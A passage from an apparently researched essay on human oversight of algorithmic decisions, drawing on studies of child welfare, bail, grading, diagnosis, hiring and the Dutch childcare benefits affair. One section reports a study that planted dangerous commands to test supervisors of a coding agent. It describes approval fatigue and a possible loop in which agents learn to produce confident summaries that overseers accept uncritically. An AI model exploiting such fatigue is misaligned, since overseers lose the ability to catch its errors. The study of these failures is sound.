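Recordings from Douglas County, also in Colorado, show how workers explain their disagreements with a score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 referrals in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026). A random subset of the referrals went to teams with access to the score. The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral. Those with access were instructed to reach an initial view before looking at the score and taking it into account.

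The workers often mentioned context that the tool lacked, even with its 460 predictors. They knew that an angry parent in a custody dispute is a less reliable source than a nurse, and they knew when a family was already getting help. In one case they argued that a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent, while the child was now staying overnight with a stepparent. They also distinguished a parent who drank at home from one who drove a child while drunk.

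These are plausible broken legs, but the workers used them selectively. They never questioned a score that matched their own judgment, and when a score differed, they usually looked for a flaw in the tool instead of reconsidering the case. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led a worker to point out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of some cuts. In the other, the team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues in charge of that case so that somebody would talk to the family.

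Some of the workers' objections rested on mistakes about the tool. For instance, they expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool did not use those records. One worker admitted to not having read the training material. The study did not follow the children afterwards, so it cannot establish who was right. But the transcripts show that a team can have a detailed, plausible reason for every override without ever testing whether those reasons are sound.

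### Managers who knew their analysts

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment in Peru that tested the effect of removing people with private information from a decision altogether. The researchers worked with the country's environmental enforcement agency, which had a backlog of cases against companies. Managers had always chosen which legal analyst would handle each case. The agency hoped an algorithm would distribute the work more evenly and reduce the number of cases that expired unfinished.

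The final sample had 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. The algorithm chose the cases for 56 analysts, and managers chose them for the other 39. The algorithm used each case's complexity, how close it was to its legal deadline and the expected length of each stage. The managers also had some idea of who wrote well, who knew the mining industry and who stayed reliable under pressure.

Analysts who received their cases from the algorithm were about 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case on time. Only about 40% of cases in the whole study finished on time, so this would be a substantial loss. The evidence is only moderately strong. The researchers randomly reshuffled the assignment of analysts 1,000 times, and a difference at least this large appeared in about 7% of the reshuffles (p = 0.07). They found no difference in the size of fines or the outcome of appeals, so analysts who received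 cases from managers do not seem to have worked faster by being careless.

The managers' advantage seems to have come from matching complex cases to experienced analysts. In their group, a case was 15.3 percentage points more likely to be complex if it went to an experienced analyst. In the algorithm's group, the difference was a statistically insignificant 3 points, and complex cases were less likely than simple ones to finish on time.

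A better algorithm could have used some of this knowledge, since the agency's records included each analyst's years of experience. However, the agency ran the algorithm in June 2023, before it had hired 34 of the analysts, so their experience could not have influenced the lists. The managers' advantage may only have been more recent information. Because the algorithm had taken over some of the analysts, the managers also had fewer than usual to think about and may have chosen more carefully. The experiment supports keeping people involved in a decision when they know something useful, but it does not rule out a system that could learn the same thing.

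### Why people misuse what they know

The Peruvian managers used what they knew without a recommendation in front of them. Combining private information with a recommendation is harder, because the person must decide how far to depart from it each time. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, find that people tend to take an average:

final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction

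Unfortunately, people keep the weight, w, about the same whether or not they have useful private information. The researchers call this naïve advice-weighting.

Suppose a shop's algorithm predicts sales of 100 notebooks next week and the manager expects 140. She gives the two figures equal weight and orders 120. If her figure is only a hunch and the algorithm is right, she has ordered 20 too many. But suppose she expects 140 because a school has just told her that it will buy 40 more than usual, and the algorithm has no access to that information. She then orders 20 too few. Always giving the figures equal weight makes her rely on the algorithm too little when she has no extra information and too much when she has some.

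In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people predicted the demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's increased their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which facts the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, reduced errors by 25%. In a third, encouraging people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced errors by 34%. Following this advice, the shop manager would start from 100, add 40 if the school had called, and otherwise leave the figure unchanged.

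Doctors can make related mistakes. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz tested professional radiologists with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions made correct decisions more likely on average only when the radiologists also had the clinical history. But the radiologists did not get all the benefit they could have from the AI. They gave its information too little weight compared with their own and ignored the overlap between the two, according to the abstract of the 2023 working paper, which is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023).

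A reviewer who ignores the overlap between their evidence and the system's counts the same evidence twice. Suppose 1 patient in 20 has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 19. A radiologist notices a shadow that is ten times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it, which raises the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of 34%. The AI flags the patient too, but only because of the same shadow. If the radiologist treats the flag as separate evidence of equal strength, they will calculate odds of 100 to 19, a probability of 84%. The correct probability is still 34%, because the flag adds no new evidence.

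The patient's history can add information that the image does not show. Suppose it mentions an old infection that often leaves a scar in the same place. That divides the odds of disease by five, to 2 to 19, or a probability of about 10%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes the double counting, under the name correlation neglect, in a general model of people who imperfectly combine private information with AI advice.

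Agarwal and his co-authors conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both. This is hard to apply to oversight, since the law may require a person to review the machine's decisions. But it suggests that pairing an expert with a good system can waste some of what each could contribute.

### When context helps

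Private information improves a decision if it is relevant, new to the system and given the right weight. The hopeful reading of premise 3 is therefore too simple, but an office can help its reviewers meet all three conditions.

Reviewers often cannot discover by themselves which facts are relevant, because they rarely learn how their cases turned out. A reviewer in the invented benefits office who stops an investigation will probably never learn whether the applicant was committing fraud. She could follow a worthless rule of thumb for years, as some of the bail judges seem to have done with telephone numbers. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about the released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, including the facts that the algorithm did not use. The benefits office could similarly investigate a random sample of the applicants its reviewers had spared,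 though this would place some burden on those who had done nothing wrong.

Reviewers need a list of the system's inputs to know whether a fact is new to the system. The caseworkers in Douglas County who wrongly thought the score included criminal records could easily have ignored a parent's conviction as already counted. An office can also add useful facts from its best reviewers to the system, as Angelova and colleagues propose for the bail algorithm. The reviewers' advantage then shrinks, and they have to stop adjusting for those facts themselves. They will still know rare facts that the system does not, since it cannot learn much from something that happens once in 10,000 applications.

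Relevance also depends on the purpose of the decision. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of shop managers who improved on an automatic ordering system because they considered the cost of handling goods in the store, which the system ignored. They did not need to predict sales better. A test that measured only the accuracy of their predictions would have missed their contribution, just as a count of fraud findings would miss the value of a social worker keeping a homeless family's payments going.

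A reviewer who sees only a single score will find it hard to judge how much weight to give a fact the system lacks. Suppose a benefits office investigates applicants who score above 0.2, and one scores 0.45, partly for having moved four times in a year. The reviewer learns from a housing officer that all four moves were evictions. If the office shows her that the score would be 0.15 without the moves, she has a good reason to stop the investigation. If it would still be 0.40, the moves account for only a small part of the score, and she should look at the rest of the file before overriding it.

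## Why informed reviewers still let faults through

A benefits reviewer may have the housing officer's note about the four evictions and see that the score would be below the cut-off without them. She then has the context that premise 3 requires, but she may still tick "proceed". After approving 200 sound flags in a row, she might skim the note and miss its point. She might read it carefully but assume that the system had another good reason for the flag. Or she might be certain that the flag is wrong and let it stand, because nobody will blame her for an investigation that the system proposed. In that last case, teaching her more about evictions would not help, because she has already noticed the fault.

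### Automation bias, anchoring and lost vigilance

People with automation bias accept a system's wrong advice, and they also miss problems that the system fails to flag. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that found both mistakes even among experts. A reviewer makes the first mistake when she approves an unfounded flag, and the second when she overlooks a doctor's letter in the file because the system's summary does not mention it. The EU's AI Act expects supervisors to be aware of this bias, though awareness may not protect them from it.

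People who see a number before forming an opinion tend to start from it and adjust too little, an effect called anchoring. A reviewer might put an applicant's chance of fraud at 10% after reading the file alone, but at 30% if she has seen a score of 0.45 first. A colleague's guess could have the same effect, so anchoring does not require special trust in machines.

When a system is nearly always right, checking it is dull and seldom turns anything up, so people become less vigilant. This can happen even when they don't trust the system very much. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident but still gave its predictions too little weight.

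### Skills that fade

Any of these problems can affect a reviewer in her first week. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower one in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when something unusual happens. But people learn to handle unusual events by doing the routine work, so automation removes the practice they need for the work left to them. Bainbridge observed that the supervisors of her day had once done the work by hand. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes her warning that automated systems were relying on skills that "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

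The benefits office would reach that point when the last caseworker who had chosen investigations by hand retired. Her successors would have seen only flagged files, so they would know little about what an ordinary application looks like. Because this kind of context comes from experience, an office can lose it without anyone deciding to.

Some evidence from medicine and aviation fits this account. Gan and Gan describe a study of several colonoscopy centres that introduced an AI system to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In procedures done without the AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. In a test of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Neither study proves that automation erodes skill. The colonoscopy doctors may have tried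 less hard or seen different patients after the introduction, and the pilot test did not show how automation affects practice.

An organisation can let skills fade without being careless. Gan and Gan model one that pays to keep its staff in practice, knowing that they will otherwise get worse. A better automated checker leaves fewer errors for skilled staff to catch while it is running, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In a numerical illustration, an organisation with a mediocre checker detects 86.8% of errors in normal operation, and one with an excellent checker detects 99.3%. When the checker first fails, staff at the first organisation still detect 75.0% of errors, but staff at the second detect 21.5%. Retraining closes most of the gap within ten periods, but errors go through in the meantime. These figures come from the model's assumptions, and no one has yet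 measured the effect in a real organisation.

### Doctors and a failing system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system was 96% accurate, but had edited its advice so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

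The participants' accuracy with the system's advice fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Half of them had to classify each sound before they saw the advice, and the accuracy of these unaided judgements did not change significantly from block to block, so the participants had not lost the ability to hear a heart murmur. Many people in this group must therefore have classified a sound correctly and then switched to the wrong answer after seeing the advice.

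Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants had to override it to answer correctly. They did so 58% of the time. Half of the recordings were normal, so they could have scored 50% by guessing at random.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. The more ambitious one is that doctors with the AI do better than the AI alone, and the more modest one is that they do no worse than doctors without it. In the first block, the participants did worse than the system, which was right 90% of the time. In the other three, they did better than the system but worse than the unaided judgements.

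Only 12.5% of participants reported unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked about changes. Their trust ratings fell slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, but their confidence in their own unaided judgements fell sooner. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

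The fault in this experiment was technical, and a hospital that compared the system's advice with later diagnoses would have found it quickly. Participants did not need to know any law or anything about a patient's life to spot it. They had the relevant knowledge and often failed to use it, which suggests that context is not enough. Nearly half had not yet worked in the profession, but experience made no difference to the results. Digital Health Insights reports a similar finding by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, whose experiments suggest that doctors are no better than lay people at spotting an AI's wrong classifications.

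In the laboratory task, doctors also could not examine a patient, look at other test results or learn later whether they had been right, all of which help them notice that something is wrong. Few real systems go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a slower decline might be harder to see or easier to discuss with colleagues. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have played a part, though this is less likely because the doctors' unaided judgements stayed steady.

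### Teachers and an unfair grade

The heart-sound experiment cannot fully separate people who missed an error from people who suspected one but deferred. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which the error was almost impossible to miss. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with five answers, each marked on the screen as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposal was either too harsh (four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8) or too lenient (only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2). The researchers randomly told each teacher that the proposal came from either a colleague or an algorithm, then measured how far the teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

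When the proposal was too harsh, the remaining error averaged 1.38 points if it carried a colleague's label and 1.58 points, about 14% more, if it carried the algorithm's. The study's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics. When the proposal was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, although the margin of error includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A test on harsh and lenient proposals together still supports the conclusion that the label mattered more for harsh grades.

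Most of the remaining error occurred even when teachers believed that a colleague, not an algorithm, had proposed the harsh grade. With the correct answers in front of them, these teachers still left almost half of the three-point mistake in place. Anchoring on the proposed grade of 5 would explain this, though the experiment had no group that graded without a proposal. Labelling the proposal as an algorithm's added another 0.2 to 0.3 points of error, which is the part that automation bias might explain.

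Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the label's effect to a belief that strict algorithms are competent. But they also found that teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The teachers gave these ratings only after choosing a grade. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* presents these groups as the least likely to challenge a harsh grade, but Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the estimates for some of the groups overlap.

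A simple program could have found the unfairly harsh grade by counting the correct answers, so the task provides little evidence about faults that require context. Several teachers commented that they would normally consider circumstances such as illness or learning difficulties. One mentioned a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. The experiment gave them no such information, and it would have counted a grade based on such knowledge as an error.

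### Recruiters who knew that the AI discriminated

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, studied an ethical fault, discrimination, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a borrowed sum to repay. The professionals earned more when the applicants they chose had done well.

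About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The instructions warned people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how gender and nationality had affected each applicant's grade.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the discriminatory AI, which also led to a bias against Italian applicants.

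The professionals did not follow either system closely, although the result looks like automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their participants as averse to algorithms. Reviewers can cause discrimination without trusting a system blindly, because even a weak influence matters if it always pushes decisions in the same direction. A shift of five percentage points would change 500 decisions in 10,000.

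The instructions described the fault, so the professionals' main problem was acting on it. The thirteen who took part in later interviews and workshops saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override. The payment rule also gave the professionals a reason to comply, since most would have earned more by always following either AI than they did by making their own choices.

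Nobody in the experiment had to discover the discrimination, which is the step that most concerns critics of technical specialists. The experiment also leaves out people who might make a recruiter act on it, such as an in-house employment lawyer or a rejected applicant who complains. But it does show that a supervisor may know exactly what is wrong with a system and still pass on its bias.

### The personal cost of disagreeing

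Self-interest can also affect a supervisor who gains nothing financially by agreeing with an algorithm. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines bail judges in Kentucky. A court officer could already tell these judges whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law left the calculation unchanged but recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money.

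In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

P(misconduct) × C(misconduct) > P(detention) × C(detention)

The left side covers the risk of releasing the defendant without money bail, and the right side covers the risk that a defendant who has to pay stays in jail. C is the criticism that the judge expects for each outcome. Suppose the judge sees a 15% chance of misconduct, which would bring 10 units of criticism, and a 50% chance of detention, which would bring 2. The left side is 1.5 and the right side is 1, so the judge requires money bail. If the law recommends release, the judge can share the blame for any misconduct with the legislature, and the expected criticism for it might fall to 6 units. The left side is then 0.9, so the judge releases the defendant without money bail, despite having learnt nothing new.

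Before the law, 90% of cases had a low or moderate rating, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32%. Afterwards, release without money bail rose by about half in cases with those ratings. The law also required judges to consider the ratings, so some of the rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she attributes an increase of 30% to 40% in borderline cases to the recommendation alone.

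Albright could not observe blame directly, but she explains in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The effect also had limits. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no impact on incarceration and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. These findings can both be true because Albright counts first bail decisions, while the brief counts people incarcerated.

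In Kentucky, an officer presented each case to a judge by telephone, and the judge decided within a few minutes. To override the recommendation, the judge only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". If anything deterred judges from disagreeing, it was probably what might happen afterwards. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after someone released on low bail killed a person. The calls came partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

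*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* compares bail judges' decisions before and after competitive elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain, but they soon returned to their usual practice. Defendants' rates of misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

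Agreeing with the algorithm for selfish reasons does not always make a decision worse, since about 90% of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The danger is greatest when the reviewer has correctly recognised a fault. In the benefits office, a flag recommends the harsh option. If the reviewer approves an investigation that finds nothing, it is one of 700 such cases a year. If she stops one and the applicant turns out to be a fraudster, she is on record as having overruled a correct flag. Even a reviewer who knows all about evictions could therefore find it safer to tick "proceed".

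### Supervising AI agents

A case reviewer deals with one decision at a time, while a person supervising an AI agent oversees a task with many steps. An agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out, for example by editing files and running commands. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires.

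One argument is that an agent produces more plans, tool calls and explanations than a person can read, and keeps asking for permission to continue. This leads to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The agent also does the work that used to keep its supervisor's skills in practice, as Bainbridge feared. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the next version on them, they will reward confident summaries that a tired person accepts without thinking. The agent would then become harder to supervise without anyone intending it.

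There is striking evidence for the fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study with 1,053 paid testers who supervised a coding agent. The researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in only 143 sessions, or 13.6%. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands. The published figures make it possible to work out how the two overlapped:

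| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic used the study to justify making the automated check the default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they would not have lost their own database if a command had deleted one. The planted commands were dangerous in a way the check's designers had anticipated. A command that was technically harmless but contrary to a client's wishes would have been a fairer test of whether human context helps.

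The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People do not lose programming knowledge within a session, so this decline is better evidence of lost vigilance than of lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues' claim about lasting damage depends on other research, such as the colonoscopy study and reports from developers who feel less familiar with their own code.

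People also seem to adapt how they direct their attention. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans, so they seem to save their scrutiny for the decisions that shape the whole task. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

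Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found something similar in interviews with 17 experienced developers. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent acted, by setting limits on it or planning with it. This helps supervisors contribute context while it can still change the result. But they found the finished code difficult to review, and some treated passing the automated tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Those developers had substituted a technical metric for their own judgement, which is what critics accuse the specialists of doing.

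Mitchell and colleagues expect the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns documents for its user to assess, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while following a plan that is still unfolding. The usage figures count against the idea that supervisors simply become passive, but they do not settle whether people will adapt, because an interruption may be unnecessary and a rejected plan may have been sound. Testing whether experienced users catch more of the serious faults would require planting such faults in their real work.

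### Remedies for the individual reviewer

Asking people to judge a case before they see the advice should prevent anchoring, because they have no number to start from. An earlier study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such measures can reduce over-reliance. In the heart-sound experiment, however, the group that judged first did worse in the last block, with 52% correct compared with 65% for the group that saw the advice first. People who judged first could still abandon a correct answer after seeing the advice. The child-protection teams in Douglas County had the opposite problem, since they also formed a view first but hardly ever changed it. Schlicker and colleagues still suggest that doctors who make their own diagnosis each time may keep their skills for longer.

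Explanations have a more awkward effect. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, gave 257 medical students advice from an AI on 3,855 diagnoses. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the average gain would be

0.9 × 4.3 − 0.1 × 4.6 = 3.4 points

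The explanations made people more likely to accept a mistake in the 10% of cases where the system was wrong, which are the cases a supervisor is there to catch. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would miss this. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recruiters could see how much an applicant's gender had counted, but this did not prevent discrimination.

According to the review that Gan and Gan cite, neither training nor instructions have prevented automation bias. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the grading experiment, told Monash University that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing a course based on this idea, but it has no results yet.

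Planted errors reveal inattentive review better than they correct it. The 97% approval rate for permission requests was not enough to tell whether the agent was excellent or its supervisors were inattentive, but planting one dangerous command per session made the difference obvious. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that employers could misuse the results to monitor staff, and that people may learn to look for the planted errors instead of the real ones.

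A manager could encourage reviewers to override more readily. In Gan and Gan's illustration, staff who accept a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% raise their detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6% without extra skill. Applied to a system with 200 faulty and 9,800 sound decisions, this would correct about 58 more faults and spoil 1,470 more sound decisions. Encouraging overrides makes sense in an emergency, or when a second person can check them with little effort, but as an everyday rule it would spoil too many sound decisions.

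Regulators in some industries require regular practice. To stay active, a licensed nuclear reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. One who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. These rules ensure that people get practice, though only a test can show whether they have learned from it. The benefits office could have each reviewer assess some randomly chosen applications every month without seeing the system's score. Reviewers would stay familiar with ordinary files and might also find some frauds that the system had missed.

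None of this would make it safer for a reviewer to disagree. The recruiters asked for guidance on when to override, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing it, along with data on their own decisions. Albright's results suggest why written guidance might work better than encouragement. If the benefits office had a rule that evictions must not count against an applicant, a reviewer who stopped such an investigation would be following the office's policy, just as the Kentucky judges were following the legislature's. The people who wrote the rule would then share the blame for a mistake. But the office can't write such a rule until somebody recognises that evictions are a problem.

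## Faults in single cases and faults across many cases

A reviewer may recognise a problem with evictions from a single file if the applicant has enclosed a letter explaining them. Other faults appear only when many files are compared. For example, an office can investigate one district twice as often as its neighbour even though each investigation looks reasonable. Knowledge of the law or of poverty does little to help a reviewer notice this, because she reads the files one at a time.

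### How many files it takes

Suppose the benefits office raises its cut-off, so that it now flags 8% of the applicants in one group and 4% in another group of the same size. A standard test for such a difference allows a 5% risk of reporting one that does not exist (the significance level) and requires an 80% chance of finding one that does (the power). The number of applications needed from each group is

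n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two flagging rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the positions on the bell curve that match the chosen significance and power. With rates of 0.08 and 0.04, this gives 7.84 × 0.112 ÷ 0.0016, or about 550 applications from each group.

A reviewer who read 40 randomly chosen applications a week, 20 from each group, would need more than six months to read 1,100. She would find an average of 1.6 flags a week in the first group and 0.8 in the second. In more than two weeks out of five, the first group would have no more flags than the second. She would not notice the difference unless she sorted the files by group and kept a tally, and the files may not state which group an applicant belongs to.

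The office's reviewers actually open only flagged files. Out of 10,000 applications, the new cut-off produces 400 flags a year in the first group and 200 in the second, or about eight and four a week. A reviewer might well notice that most of her files come from the first group, but she can't tell whether the office flags people in that group more readily or whether more of them apply. If she knew that the groups were equally large, she could detect the imbalance from about 70 flagged files, or six weeks of work, as reliably as from the 1,100 mixed ones. She would still have to find out whether there was a good reason for the imbalance.

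The statisticians have the opposite difficulty, because a wrong done to one person can be too small to notice in their totals. Suppose the system confuses a woman's records with those of a namesake who has a full-time job, and the office stops her payments while it investigates. In the yearly results given earlier, needless investigations rise from 700 to 701, and the share of innocent applicants flagged rises from 7.37% to 7.38%. No statistician would look into that change, but a reviewer who opened the file might see that the woman appears to work in two cities on the same day. Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. If a rule underpays 50 people and overpays 50 others by the same amount, the average payment is correct even though all 100 decisions are wrong.

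### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time, systemic and compliance layers of oversight, which are meant to deal with both difficulties. In their medical example, a radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting the AI's report on a particular patient. A clinical safety officer provides systemic oversight by looking for patterns in the errors across many scans, since some warning signs "emerge only at aggregate levels". In the compliance layer, an officer can use patients' reports to demand that the developers retrain the model. One person may fill several of these roles. An overseer who detects a risk she cannot reduce is supposed to pass it to another layer.

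In the benefits office, each layer would need something from the other two. The reviewers need the statisticians to give them the flagging rate for each group and the list of inputs, and they need the compliance officer to tell them which inputs the law forbids. The statisticians need the reviewers' reasons for overriding the system, in a form they can count. If five reviewers each write eight notes about evictions in a year, each may think this unremarkable, but a statistician who sees all 40 would have reason to examine the formula. The compliance officer needs the totals to recognise indirect discrimination, and some complete files to find out what the office did to the people in them.

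Adding layers of oversight creates a risk that each overseer might leave the responsibility to another. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers. The framework also describes where information should go, but it doesn't show that organisations send it there. Official inquiries into two welfare scandals have traced in detail where the information went instead.

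### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authorities pay childcare benefit in advance and recover any overpayment later. About 583,000 households were receiving it when the country's data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined how the authorities used nationality. The regulator published its findings in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

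From 2013, the authorities' benefits department used a risk classification model that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It gave each new application or change a score between 0 and 1, based on several dozen indicators such as the distance between the family's home and the daycare centre. Every month, officials checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Lacking it raised the score, although the department's director told the regulator that this was never enough by itself to make a score high. The regulator found the indicator in records from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authorities said they had used it since 2013. The model treated anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, although the Associated Press (2020) reported that the tax office had targeted people for having two nationalities.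 The department did keep data on second nationalities that it did not need. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it still held such data on 1.4 million Dutch citizens in 2018.

The officials who checked the high-scoring applications could not see which indicators had produced the score. The tax authorities confirmed to the regulator that these officials did not know why the system had selected a case. Even an expert in discrimination law would have seen only an application with, for example, a missing signature, and could not have told that the applicant's nationality had contributed to its selection.

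The department could have checked whether the model was singling out foreigners by comparing the list of selected applications with a count of applicants by nationality. In July 2013 it had ordered such a count every month, hoping that sudden rises would reveal organised fraud. But it was looking for fraud by foreign applicants and seems not to have considered unfairness to them. Staff later deleted the results, so the regulator could not establish how often anyone had run the count.

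Staff removed the nationality indicator in October 2018 only because it no longer improved predictions when they retrained the model. Its use had been unlawful, but the removal did not depend on anyone recognising that.

The regulator received a tip-off in April 2017 and asked the tax authorities about it, which replied in July that they did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The department's director did not admit until April 2019 that this reply had been wrong or incomplete. The regulator concluded that this use of nationality was unnecessary and discriminatory. In November 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other violations (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

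Some people outside the department saw a pattern. A daycare centre in Almere realised that half of its parents had lost the benefit and that almost all of those parents had foreign backgrounds, according to Dutch News' *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019). The centre also knew the parents who had kept the benefit, so it could compare the two groups, which a reviewer who sees only the selected files cannot do. The model may not have caused this pattern, because the tax authorities also investigated whole childcare organisations they suspected of fraud.

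Selection by the model could bring families years of hardship. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the authorities suspended payments as soon as the model selected someone. They could reclaim everything a family had received over a missing signature or a late contribution to the childcare costs, and the total could easily reach tens of thousands of euros. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they automatically assumed intent or gross negligence, and the parent could not repay in instalments. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. The government had resigned that January, after a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", according to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national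 families* (2021).

The model accounts for only part of this. At 100 applications a month from 2013 to October 2018, it would have sent officials applications from fewer than 7,000 families, even if no family came up twice. Amnesty International describes the model as a small but important part of the affair. The rest came from harsh rules, investigations of whole organisations, and pressure to recover enough money to pay for the fraud checks.

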